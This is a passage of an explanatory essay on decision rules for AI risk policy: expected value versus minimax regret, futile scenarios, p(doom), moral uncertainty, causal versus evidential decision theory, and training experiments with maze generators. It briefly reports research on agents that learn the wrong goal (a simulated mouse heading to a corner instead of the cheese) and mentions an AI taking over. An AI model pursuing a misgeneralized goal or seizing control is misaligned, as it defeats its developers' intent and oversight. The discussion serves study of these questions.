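A scenario in which Prepare and Race have the same payoff adds zero to this sum, whatever that payoff is and however probable the scenario. Suppose the planner gives Solvable and Rival 5% each and divides the other 90% between Default success and Hopeless. Prepare scores 60 more than Race in Solvable and 20 less in Rival, so its expected payoff is higher by 3 minus 1, or 2 points. If the whole 90% is on Hopeless, Race averages 4.5 and Prepare 6.5. If it is all on Default success, the averages are 94.5 and 96.5.

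When Solvable and Rival were the only scenarios and equally likely, Prepare led by 20 points. Adding futile scenarios shrinks that lead in proportion to their probability but does not change which option is ahead. Prepare beats Race whenever Rival is less than three times as probable as Solvable, the same condition as the 75% threshold in the two-scenario table.

This assumes that the futile scenario takes its probability evenly from the others. Suppose a planner starts with 40% on Solvable and 60% on Rival, which puts Prepare 12 points ahead. New evidence then suggests that alignment may be impossible, and the planner moves 30 percentage points from Solvable to Hopeless. Race is now 6 points ahead because Solvable has lost most of its weight, even though the Hopeless column still adds nothing to the comparison. Officials using expected value, unlike those using minimax regret, may therefore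 have to settle whether alignment is possible before they can agree on a strategy.

Anderson and Zachary point out that minimising expected regret is the same as minimising expected cost. In terms of payoffs, an option's expected regret is

$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,R(o,s)=\sum_{s} p(s)\max_{o'}u(o',s)-\sum_{s} p(s)\,u(o,s)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every option, so the option with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected value. With equal odds in the original table, that term is 75, and the expected regrets are 30 for Race, 10 for Prepare and 40 for Halt alone. A planner using expected value and one using minimax regret can therefore work from the same table of regrets.

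### The sure-thing principle

The general principle behind this cancellation comes from Savage, who introduces it with a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and formalized it as a postulate that if two options have the same payoffs in some scenarios, replacing those shared payoffs with any other shared payoffs must not change which option the planner prefers.

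The economist Maurice Allais devised a test that many people fail. It uses a lottery with a hundred tickets, and the prizes depend on which gamble the player chooses.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 because half a million for certain seems too good to risk. Many of the same people choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. Savage had the same reaction at first. He then noticed that if one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, "it will not matter" which gamble in a pair he holds, and that the two choices are identical on the first eleven tickets. He decided that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and regarded his initial preference as an error.

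In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 are a futile scenario, with a good payoff in the first choice and a bad one in the second. A government would show the same pattern if it played safe when AI was 89% likely to turn out well whatever it chose, but gambled when catastrophe was 89% likely whatever it chose, with the same stakes in the remaining 11% both times.

The principle is open to dispute. Someone might say that losing a guaranteed fortune is worse than failing to win an unlikely one, and so lower the payoff of ticket 1 under Gamble 2. The two choices are then no longer parallel, and the common answers don't violate the principle. Savage accepted some such reinterpretations but warned that strained ones make the theory empty. He also conceded that anyone who still holds the common preferences after careful thought must abandon or modify the principle.

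Minimax regret obeys the principle only for scenarios in which every option on the list has the same payoff. That payoff is then also the best one, so every regret is zero. With the global moratorium on the list, Race and Prepare tie because both score 60 points below it in Hopeless. If both had scored 50 there instead, each would have had a regret of 10, and Prepare would have beaten Race with a maximum regret of 20 against 60. The payoff they share in Hopeless affects how they compare because their regret depends on a third option's payoff. Under expected value, the moratorium has no effect on the gap between Race and Prepare. Maximin breaks the principle even when every option has the same payoff, as the ties in the Hopeless column showed.

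### Preparing at a cost

So far, preparing has had no downside in the futile scenarios. Suppose instead that it has a downside of 5 points in every scenario, for example because safeguards take money and staff from other work.

| Option | Solvable | Rival | Default success | Hopeless | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| Prepare | 75 | 45 | 95 | −5 | 25 |
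| Halt alone | 60 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Default success and Hopeless are now only nearly futile. Prepare's regret of 5 in each is far too small to displace it under minimax regret. For expected value, let $q$ be the combined probability of Solvable and Rival, divided equally between them. Prepare's lead over Race is

$$20q-5$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 25%. The threshold is the cost divided by the average advantage that preparing would have if it were free and the scenario were certain to be responsive. It therefore depends on the balance between the responsive scenarios. If Solvable has three quarters of their probability, the advantage is 40 and the threshold falls to 12.5%. If Solvable has only one quarter, the advantage is zero and no probability justifies the cost.

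Suppose a fatalist puts 90% on Hopeless, an optimist puts 90% on Default success, and each splits the remaining 10% equally across the responsive scenarios. The fatalist expects 4.5 points from racing and the optimist expects 94.5, but for both of them Prepare is 3 points behind Race, so under expected value both should choose Race. Under minimax regret both should choose Prepare, because its maximum regret is smaller however unlikely the responsive scenarios are, even at one in a million.

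When only two options are in contention, minimax regret makes the same choice as an expected-value planner who puts half the probability on the scenario where the first option's lead is largest and half on the scenario where the second option's lead is largest. Here Prepare leads by 55 in Solvable and Race leads by 25 in Rival, so Prepare wins by 15 on average. A planner who uses minimax regret thus acts as if certain that the choice matters. This is why Prepare remains the choice at any cost below 20, its full advantage when only Solvable and Rival are possible.

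### Which verdict is right

The case for expected value is that a planner who always gives up the 5 points to prepare will usually get nothing in return. Suppose a government faces a hundred separate dangers like this one, each with a 1% chance of being responsive. Preparing for all of them uses 500 points. On average, one danger turns out to be responsive and preparing for it gains 20 points, so the government loses 480 overall. A government using minimax regret would still prepare for every danger, even if it considered all hundred together, because the worst combination is the one in which racing fails everywhere.

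This argument is weaker when the stakes are higher. If preparing were worth 2,000 points on average in the responsive scenarios, the threshold would be 0.25%, and both the fatalist and the optimist should still prepare. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that until physicists had done extensive calculations, this hypothesis would have dominated any expected-value assessment of the test. They think it would be absurd to treat the destruction of the planet as less bad for that reason, but they admit that there is no wholly satisfactory way to handle tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. If some payoffs are infinite, the expected value can be undefined, in which case the rule can't guide the choice.

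The fatalist's excuse also depends on whom preparing makes worse off, and when. If preparing only reduces prosperity after advanced AI arrives, it makes nobody worse off in Hopeless, where there is no such prosperity. Prepare's expected value is then 1.5 points ahead for the fatalist and still 3 points behind for the optimist. A fatalist can therefore defend saving the effort only if the loss comes before the catastrophe, as it does when safeguards use money that people would otherwise have spent on living better now.

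Savage doubted minimax regret but gave the best defence of it he could. A critic might object that, by the planner's own probabilities, another option has lower expected regret. The planner can reply that those probabilities are vague, whereas the maximum loss from the minimax-regret option is known. For example, a planner might estimate $q$ at 10% but not be surprised by 30%, which is on the other side of the 25% threshold. Savage thought the reply persuasive only when the maximum loss is small compared with what the alternatives could lose, leaving aside scenarios that are almost incredible. In the example, the maximum loss is 25 and racing could lose 55, so the reply has some force. It has much less if the planner has good reason to think Solvable almost impossible.

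Savage also reinterpreted the rule as a way for people with different probabilities to decide together. Each column then stands for a person instead of a scenario. A member's loss from an option is how far they expect it to fall short of the option they think best, and the group picks the option whose largest loss to any member is smallest. Suppose nine members of a panel of ten are certain of Hopeless, the tenth thinks Solvable and Rival equally likely, and preparing has a cost of 5. Each of the nine loses 5 if the group prepares, and the tenth loses 15 if the group races, so the group prepares. Savage called the rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because the number of people who hold an opinion makes no difference. He suggested averaging the members' losses as a more democratic method, which would lead the panel to race, with an average loss of 1.5 against 4.5. He also worried that members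 might lie about their probabilities to influence the result.

### Avoidable and unavoidable doom in forecasts

Public debate often reduces AI risk to a single number, p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. This number includes both catastrophes that a choice could prevent and catastrophes that it could not. Three forecasters might hold the following views.

| Forecaster | Doom if the country races | Doom if it prepares | Reduction |
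|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Second | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Third | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

If the country is currently racing, the first two forecasters will report the same p(doom), but only the second has a reason to support preparing. The third sounds far more alarmed than the second, but both think preparing would reduce the probability of doom by the same amount. If they also agree about the costs, they should recommend the same policy. Choosing a policy requires the probability of doom under each option, which a single p(doom) does not provide. For example, the extinction estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament do not show how much of the risk a policy could remove.

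A forecast can also include the policy response the forecaster expects. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15% if a government drops its safety programme and 3% if it continues, and thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the government will drop it. This person's p(doom) is 5%. A minister who cancelled the programme because of that 5% figure would raise the risk to 15%.

*Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should give up the term because it covers many different questions with very different probabilities. Another post, *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, argues that getting the number exactly right matters little. A commenter on that post compares humanity to a person in a car whose brakes have failed on a steep road towards a cliff. The commenter splits p(doom) into whether the action people take will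 succeed and whether they would survive the crash, and adds that once people have chosen the right action, its chance of success no longer matters because they must do their best anyway. That is true once they have chosen, but to choose, they need to know how much more likely one action is to succeed than another, and whether the difference is worth what they would give up for it.

A more precise estimate of $q$ helps a planner only if the current range includes the threshold. With a threshold of 25%, a planner who is sure that $q$ lies between 40% and 90% doesn't need to narrow that range, but one whose range is 10% to 40% does. It is more useful to refine the probability that the choice matters than p(doom) itself, since that probability can be low when p(doom) is very high or very low. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a forum question, suggests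 moving from the overall risk to narrower questions, such as whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources from taking over. Answers to those questions are more relevant to what a defensive policy could achieve.

Estimates of how much to spend on safety also depend on how much of the risk is avoidable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs economic growth of up to 30% a year against the risk of extinction. Even with risk parameters of 1%, the low end of the range among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. The calculation compares a world with risky AI to one in which the good outcome is certain, so it treats all the risk as avoidable. If part of the risk came from hopeless scenarios, no amount of spending could guarantee the good outcome, and the planner would pay less. The paper's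 claim that society underinvests could still be right. If nine tenths of the risk were unavoidable and the planner's willingness to pay fell in proportion, it would still be about 1% of consumption, while actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy.

### Theories that rank every option equally

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is true. The columns of the table are then theories instead of scenarios, and each cell shows how much reason a theory gives for an option. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, considers theories on which all options are equally good. Such a theory is like a futile scenario, so someone who is 99% confident in it can set it aside and act on the theories that share the remaining 1%. For theories that only shrink the differences between options, Ross weighs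 the theory's probability against its disparity, which is the value of the best option minus the average value of the others. In the original AI table, the disparity is 40 in both Solvable and Rival and 0 in each futile scenario.

Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, applies the same reasoning to charity. Suppose a person can either give $500 to the poor or buy a new television, and is unsure whether giving is a duty or merely admirable. If it is a duty, the person should give. If it is merely admirable, giving is still at least as good as buying the television. Tarsney concludes that the person is rationally required to give. As with the free version of Prepare, this works at any probability of a duty above zero. It stops working if the person has more reason overall to buy the television when giving is merely admirable, because giving would then be the worse choice in that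 case and the probabilities would matter again.

Ross extends the argument to nihilism, the view that nothing is better than, worse than, or equally as good as anything else. In one example, a runaway trolley is about to kill people, and the person at the switch has a credence of 0.01 in a theory that favours sending it left and 0.99 in nihilism. Ross argues that left is the rational choice, because the first theory gives a reason to send it left and nihilism gives no reason against.

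But nihilism assigns no values at all, so in 2013 the philosopher William MacAskill objected that any credence in it, however small, leaves every option's expected value undefined. Ross's argument avoids calculating expected value by using a dominance rule, under which a person should choose one option over another if some theories favour it and none favours the other. MacAskill showed that this rule can produce circular choices when theories leave some options unranked. In Tarsney's presentation of the case, one theory ranks O above P and cannot compare Q with either. A second ranks P above Q and cannot compare O, and a third ranks Q above O and cannot compare P. Under the rule, the person should then choose O over P, P over Q and Q over O. MacAskill's safer rule favours an option only if some theories favour it and all the others rank the two options as equal, which nihilism does not do.

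Tarsney repairs the argument with a weaker definition of equality, taken from the philosopher John Broome. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other and both are better than, and worse than, exactly the same things. Under nihilism, nothing is better than anything else, so any two options are equal and nihilism becomes a futile column after all. This definition also avoids the circle, because in the first theory O is better than P and Q is not, so O and Q are not equal.

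Nihilism poses a harder problem if it denies that there is anything a person should do. The rule of dominance is a claim about what people should do, so someone 99% confident in this kind of nihilism can be at most 1% confident in the rule. Tarsney tentatively answers that at least one principle of rational choice must apply to people whether or not they believe it. Otherwise, anyone who doubted a principle would need another principle for handling that doubt, and so on without end.

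Theories with partial gaps cause a similar problem. *Moral Uncertainty* describes someone who is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and gives the remaining 0.01% to a theory that cannot compare one person's wellbeing with another's. The person can save a hundred lives or prevent a stranger's headache. One natural method is to fill the gaps with numbers in every permissible way and recommend an option only if it comes out best every time. But the second theory permits a value of a trillion for preventing the headache and 1 for saving the lives. Even at 0.01%, this outweighs the million points that utilitarianism gives to saving the lives, so the method recommends neither option. The book replies that nothing justifies putting the filled-in numbers on the same scale as the utilitarian ones.

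The same difficulty can arise in a decision table, for instance when a future is so strange that nobody can say whether one strategy turned out better than another. Entering the same number throughout that column makes the future futile, so it cancels, but doing so means judging the options equally good there. If the planner has no basis for comparing them, the column should stay blank, and expected value gives no ranking until someone defends a way of leaving the column out.

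## When the choice affects which scenario comes true

The results so far assume that the planner's choice doesn't affect which scenario comes true. If it does, a scenario in which every option has the same payoff can still matter, because one option may make that scenario more likely than another does.

Anderson and Zachary make the same assumption. They set aside self-reinforcing decisions, which make the futures that suit them more likely, and sequences of decisions in which an early choice opens up or closes off later ones. They think a simple table is still a useful starting point for these problems. An argument more than two thousand years old shows what can go wrong when someone uses such a table without checking the assumption.

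### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers gave the Idle Argument (*argos logos*) its name because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero sets it out in *De Fato* ("On Fate", trans. H. Rackham, 1942) with the example of a patient deciding whether to call a doctor. The argument goes that the patient is fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not they call a doctor, so there is no point in calling.

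Cicero adds that the argument can be made without assuming fate. It can start instead from the premise that the statement "you will recover" has always been either true or false, and the rest follows as before. A forecaster who doesn't believe in fate can therefore make the same mistake.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that fate settles everything, but he rejected the argument that calling a doctor is therefore pointless. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. "Socrates will die on that day" is simple if Socrates will die then whatever he does. "Laius will have a son, Oedipus" is complex, because even if the birth is fated, it depends on Laius sleeping with a woman. Milo's wrestling at Olympia is also complex, because he needs an opponent. The patient's recovery may likewise depend on the doctor, in which case fate has settled both the call and the recovery. According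 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, even if earlier causes guarantee that the patient will recover, it can still be true that they would die without treatment.

The sceptic Carneades also thought the Idle Argument careless, and he argued against fate in a different way. He argued that if earlier causes necessitate everything, nothing is in our power, but some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. A planner can fill in a decision table without settling whether Carneades or Chrysippus was right. The table lists what would happen under each option, which is the same whether or not earlier causes determine the patient's choice.

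### The air-raid shelter

In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett describes a version that was popular in London during the Second World War. A siren sounds and someone sets off for a shelter. A fatalist objects that the person either will or will not be killed by a bomb. If they will, any precautions will be ineffective, and if they will not, precautions are superfluous. Some people applied this to individual bombs, saying that each one either had a person's number on it or did not.

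Dummett disputes the fatalist's claim that the survivor's precautions are superfluous. The fatalist infers "if you do not take shelter, you will not be killed" from "you will not be killed". Dummett accepts that this inference is valid in some senses of "if". In one of them, which is standard in logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. For anyone who takes shelter, then, "if you do not take shelter, you will not be killed" and "if you do not take shelter, you will be killed" are both true. So the fatalist's statement does not show that sheltering is useless, because it can be true of someone who survives by sheltering and would otherwise have been killed.

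Dummett accepts the other half of the argument, that if a person is going to be killed, any precautions they take will be ineffective. But this applies only to the precautions the person actually takes. Someone who stays at home and dies there might have lived if they had gone to the shelter.

### Outcomes in place of scenarios

In a decision table, the mistake is to use an outcome as a column heading. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student deciding whether to study for an exam draws up this table.

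| Option | Will pass | Will not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is more fun, so it has the higher payoff in both columns. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend it, and so does expected value if the student uses the same probability of passing for both choices. But the student is 90% confident of passing if they study and only 20% confident if they don't. With those probabilities, the expected payoff is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

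Scenarios such as "we are doomed" and "we are safe" are also outcomes of the choice. Suppose a country has a 50% chance of catastrophe if it races and a 20% chance if it prepares. Survival is worth 100 points, minus 5 if the country prepares.

| Option | We are doomed | We are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 0 | 95 |

The left-hand column looks futile and the right-hand one nearly futile. Race has a maximum regret of 0 and Prepare has 5, so minimax regret picks Race. But preparing raises the chance of survival from 50% to 80%, so Prepare has an expected payoff of 76, compared with 50 for Race.

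The left-hand column contains only zeros because a "doomed" scenario is defined as one where every option ends in catastrophe. The equal payoffs are therefore no evidence that the options are equally useless. An optimist can make the same mistake with the right-hand column. If they expect AI to be safe because laboratories will work hard on safety, but give Race the same safe outcome, they have assumed that AI would be safe without that work.

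### Defining scenarios by what would happen

A planner who uses expected value can keep the faulty columns and let their probabilities vary with the option. This method comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Each payoff is multiplied by the probability of the scenario given that option:

$$\sum_{s} p(s \mid o)\,u(o,s)$$

It produced the figures of 0.1 and −0.6 for the student and 50 and 76 for the country. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* presents it as an improvement on Savage's theory because it still applies when scenarios depend on options. Savage could reply that the student has chosen the wrong columns. But according to *Lecture 3*, a set of lecture notes on causal decision theory, Savage's framework has no good way to express the requirement that scenarios be independent of options, at least if independence means probabilistic independence.

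Minimax regret and maximin have no probabilities to adjust, so a planner who uses them has to change the columns. The planner starts by asking what would happen if each option were taken, a question that Gibbard and Harper (1978) put at the centre of rational choice in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Dummett had avoided relying on this sense of "if" because it was hard to explain. In 1968 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that "if A happened, B would happen" is true when B is true in the possible world most like ours in which A happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the use of such statements in expected value to a 1972 letter by Stalnaker, and Gibbard and Harper developed the idea.

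With two options and two outcomes, there are four possibilities. The country may be doomed either way, doomed only if it races, doomed only if it prepares, or safe either way. Nothing the country does now affects which of these is true, just as taking shelter does not affect whether a house is in the path of a bomb.

Suppose for now that preparing never causes a catastrophe that racing would have avoided. The 20% chance of catastrophe after preparing must then come entirely from worlds that are doomed either way. Racing adds 30 percentage points, which is the probability that the world is doomed only if we race. The remaining 50% is the probability that it is safe either way.

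| Option | Doomed either way (20%) | Doomed only if we race (30%) | Safe either way (50%) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Prepare | 0 | 95 | 95 | 5 |

Expected value gives 50 for Race and 76 for Prepare, as Jeffrey's method did. Minimax regret now picks Prepare, because racing has a regret of 95 in the responsive scenario that the "We are doomed" column had hidden.

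The same fix works for Anderson and Zachary's self-reinforcing decisions. They point out that whether British homes switch to hydrogen heating will depend partly on what the government does. A planner deciding how many power stations to build may be able to take the outcome as given, but a government deciding whether to build hydrogen pipes cannot. Suppose the government must choose between building pipes and strengthening the electricity grid. Pipes score 80 if homes use hydrogen and 20 if they use electric heat pumps. The grid scores 30 if homes use hydrogen and 70 if they use heat pumps. Each option has a maximum regret of 50, so they tie.

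But households cannot use hydrogen without the pipes, so the grid's score of 30 is for an outcome that cannot happen. The government should ask what households would do under each option. If they would use whatever it builds, pipes score 80 and the grid scores 70. If they would choose heat pumps anyway, pipes score 20 and the grid scores 70. The maximum regret is then 50 for pipes and 10 for the grid, so minimax regret picks the grid.

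### If preparing can also cause a catastrophe

The assumption that preparing never causes doom is a strong one, because slowing down could let a reckless rival take the lead. Let $x$ be the probability of "doomed only if we prepare". The overall chances of 50% and 20% then give the four scenarios these probabilities:

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Doomed either way | $20\% - x$ |
| Doomed only if we race | $30\% + x$ |
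| Doomed only if we prepare | $x$ |
| Safe either way | $50\% - x$ |

The two overall chances do not determine $x$, which could be anything from 0 to 20%. A planner who uses expected value does not need to know $x$, because the averages are 50 and 76 whatever it is.

Minimax regret switches to Race if $x$ is above zero, even if it is only one in a million. In the new column, Race scores 100 and Prepare scores 0, so Prepare's maximum regret rises to 100, while Race's stays at 95. The two catastrophes produce almost equal regret, so the 5 points that preparing uses up decide the choice.

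These columns may also not make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. If the development of AI involves similar chance events, there may be no fact about whether racing would have ended in catastrophe, only a probability that it would. Two later versions of causal decision theory avoid the problem. Brian Skyrms takes each possible combination of the factors a person's choice can't influence, and averages over the factors it may influence. David Lewis makes each column a complete hypothesis about how the things a person cares about depend on their choice.

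With this approach, a planner can define each column by how likely doom is under each option. Each payoff is then an average weighted by the corresponding chance of doom.

| Option | Preparing cuts the risk from 50% to 20% | The risk is 30% either way | Preparing raises the risk from 20% to 30% | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50 | 70 | 80 | 26 |
| Prepare | 76 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 13.5 |

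Prepare is the minimax regret choice, although one column allows for preparing to backfire. Race would replace it only if the planner took seriously a hypothesis in which preparing raised the risk from 20% to more than about 43%. The disagreement is now about how much harm preparing could plausibly do, which people can discuss with evidence. The drawback is that the planner has to put numbers on the risk within each column, which some people adopt minimax regret to avoid.

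### Causing doom and being a sign of it

Probabilities that vary with the option can mislead if the option is only a sign of the scenario, not a cause of it. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines someone who believes this, gains 1 point from smoking and loses 10 from cancer. They think smokers have an 80% chance of cancer and non-smokers 20%. Jeffrey's method gives −7 for smoking and −2 for not smoking, so not smoking scores higher. But by their own beliefs, stopping would not reduce their chance of cancer.

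The figures of 50% and 20% could mislead a country in the same way. Suppose forecasters expect tense international rivalry to make a government more likely to race and catastrophe more likely. Racing would then be a sign of danger even if it didn't add to the danger. In the extreme case, the rivalry would account for the whole 30-point difference, and "doomed only if we race" would have a probability of zero. Doom would then be a futile scenario, and preparing would only use up 5 points.

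Defenders of Jeffrey's method, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, reply that a smoker who already feels a strong desire to smoke has the evidence about the gene, so lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. Similarly, a government that knows how tense its rivalries are should use that knowledge to estimate the risk of each option. Its choice then reveals little more about those rivalries.

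The two approaches still disagree when one decision-maker resembles another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that person goes free and the other serves eight. Suppose one prisoner is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. The expected sentence is 2.4 years for staying silent and 4 years for confessing, so evidential decision theory recommends silence. Causal decision theory recommends confessing, because the choice has no influence on the other prisoner and confessing shortens the sentence whatever the other does.

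Two governments that reason alike could face a similar problem over AI. If catastrophe comes because the rival builds a fatal system, a causal planner can treat that scenario as futile when nothing its own country does would change the rival's decision. An evidential planner might still want to halt, because halting would be evidence that the rival is halting too. Newcomb's problem divides causal and evidential decision theory in the same way, and philosophers have argued about it for over fifty years without reaching agreement. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) proves a theorem that leads to either theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities, so the mathematics of averaging does not settle which theory is right.

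Governments usually watch and respond to each other, so each has some causal influence over the other. A planner can then make the rival's response part of the scenario, for example "the rival would stop if we stopped". The earlier comparison of a treaty that others would accept with one they would refuse used scenarios of this kind.

### What is still futile

After the repair, a doom scenario is futile only if catastrophe would follow under every option on the list. Such scenarios match Chrysippus's simple facts, which hold whatever a person does. The probability of futile doom can therefore be no higher than the chance of doom under the safest option. In the example, that limit is 20%, even though a forecaster who expects the country to race would put the chance of doom at 50%. Adding a moratorium that reduced the chance of catastrophe to 5% would lower the limit to 5%.

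Likewise, worlds that are safe under every option can't be more likely than survival under the riskiest option, which is 50% here. If $x$ is zero, futile worlds, whether safe or doomed, have a total probability of 70%, and the choice decides whether people survive in the other 30%. If $x$ is 20%, the total for futile worlds falls to 30%. Worlds that are safe either way are only nearly futile, because preparing still uses up 5 points.

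The Stoics Zeno and Chrysippus reportedly compared people to a dog tied to a cart, which goes where the cart goes whether it walks or is dragged. The destination is the same, but being dragged is worse, so the dog's situation is nearly futile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chrysippus probably did not mean that outcomes are fixed whatever people decide, since that would contradict his reply to the Idle Argument.

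The Hopeless scenario in the running example passes the test, because in it alignment is out of reach and someone builds the fatal system whatever the country does. A forecast of doom alone doesn't establish this, so a planner who has only a forecast needs to ask why the forecaster expects catastrophe and whether that reason would still hold under each option. If the forecaster expects catastrophe because the country will probably race, the forecast is no reason to think that preparing would fail.

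## Experiments with impossible training tasks

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice between rules when they train AI agents, and they can test the rules by experiment. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. To prepare the agent for tasks it has never seen, researchers often write a program, called a generator, that produces varied training tasks. For a maze, the generator chooses the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. Researchers have to set a rule for which mazes it should favour, and some of the mazes it could build are impossible to solve because walls surround the goal.

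An unsolvable maze is a futile scenario, because every way of moving through it scores zero. In the decision table for training, each column is a task, each row is a complete way for the agent to behave, and each payoff is a score. Dennis and colleagues matched three training methods to three decision rules, and their theorem about reliable options came from this work.

| Tasks the generator prefers | Decision rule |
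|---|---|
| None, it picks tasks at random | Equal odds |
| Tasks in which the agent scores worst | Maximin |
| Tasks in which the agent has the most regret | Minimax regret |

They also proved that almost any decision rule corresponds to some way of choosing tasks to suit the current agent. The main condition is that the rule never ranks option A above option B when B's worst payoff is higher than A's best.

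### Estimating regret with a second agent

Calculating an agent's regret requires the best possible score in each task, which researchers rarely know. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates regret by training a second agent alongside the first. Both agents attempt each new task several times, and the estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. The generator and the second agent learn to increase this difference, while the first agent learns to reduce it.

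If the goal is walled in, both agents score zero, so the generator earns nothing for building the maze. It also earns nothing for a maze that both agents solve equally well. It earns most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, because the score includes a bonus for speed. An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ of the $T$ steps allowed scores

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}$$

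and an agent that never reaches it scores 0. Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the first agent fails. The generator earns 0.91 if the second agent needs 25 steps, but only 0.55 if it needs 125. Once the first agent has learned the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones to earn anything.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the first agent has the smallest possible maximum regret. They treat the generator and the second agent as a single opponent whose gain is the first agent's loss, then apply the standard theorem for such two-player games. Training may never reach such a point, so the method also needed testing.

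### Mazes and a hopping robot

The test used mazes on a 15-by-15 grid, including a border wall. The generator placed the start, the goal and up to 50 walls, and the agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch of squares. For each method, the researchers trained agents from five random seeds and gave each agent ten trials in every test maze. A person designed the two hardest test mazes, Labyrinth and Maze, and no agent had trained on them.

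| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Maximin | 10% | 0% |
| Minimax regret | 40% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 trials, so 40% means 20 successes. The gaps are still large, and they widened as the mazes became harder. When the test mazes differed from the training mazes only in the number of walls, all three methods did well, although the maximin agent fell behind with 50 walls. During training, the maximin agent never learned to solve longer mazes than the randomly trained agent could.

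Maximin training failed more completely with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forwards while the generator applies forces to its joints. The researchers first limited these forces to a tenth of the robot's strength, then raised the limit to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. After that, the maximin generator made the task unsolvable, and the robot's score fell to zero and stayed there. The regret generator kept the task feasible, and its robot performed better when mass and friction changed.

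Ignoring impossible tasks becomes a problem when the generator produces little else. Dennis and colleagues tried a generator that went through the grid square by square and could put a wall on any of them. Agents trained this way solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the design they adopted. They suspected that the square-by-square generator built mostly impossible mazes because it starts out choosing at random. If so, both agents score zero on almost every maze and the generator has no regret to learn from, just as a planner has no basis for choosing when every scenario is futile.

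### Rare tasks that reveal the wrong goal

Random training has a different weakness, which is that rare tasks barely affect the average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner during training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is somewhere else in only 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner can then come within 0.01 of the best possible average, so training that is accurate only to that margin may produce it. If people then use the agent in mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere, it will usually fail.

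A generator that selects mazes for high regret will move the cheese, because the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose maximum regret is nearly as small as possible cannot have learned the wrong goal in this way. In their experiments, random training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal, and regret-based training produced fewer of them but did not eliminate them.

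Maximin does not give the same protection if some tasks are nearly impossible. When the best possible score in one maze is close to zero, every agent comes close to the best achievable worst-case score, even the one that ignores the cheese.

### Regret that training cannot remove

Minimax regret has its own problem with tasks that an agent can solve only by luck. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal in the left arm and one with it in the right. The agent must pick an arm without seeing the goal. It scores 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the other, so guessing averages 0 and has a regret of 1 in both mazes. No agent can get its regret below 1 in both. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0, so regret is at most 0.9.

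| Agent | T-maze, goal on left | T-maze, goal on right | Ordinary maze | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes and solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Guesses in T-mazes and fails ordinary mazes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The T-mazes are not futile, since the right guess scores 2 points more than the wrong one. But the agent cannot tell the two mazes apart, so some of its regret is irreducible. The two agents in the table tie because an improvement in one column does not help if the largest regret is in another. Minimax regret can ignore useful evidence for the same reason, as Parmigiani proved.

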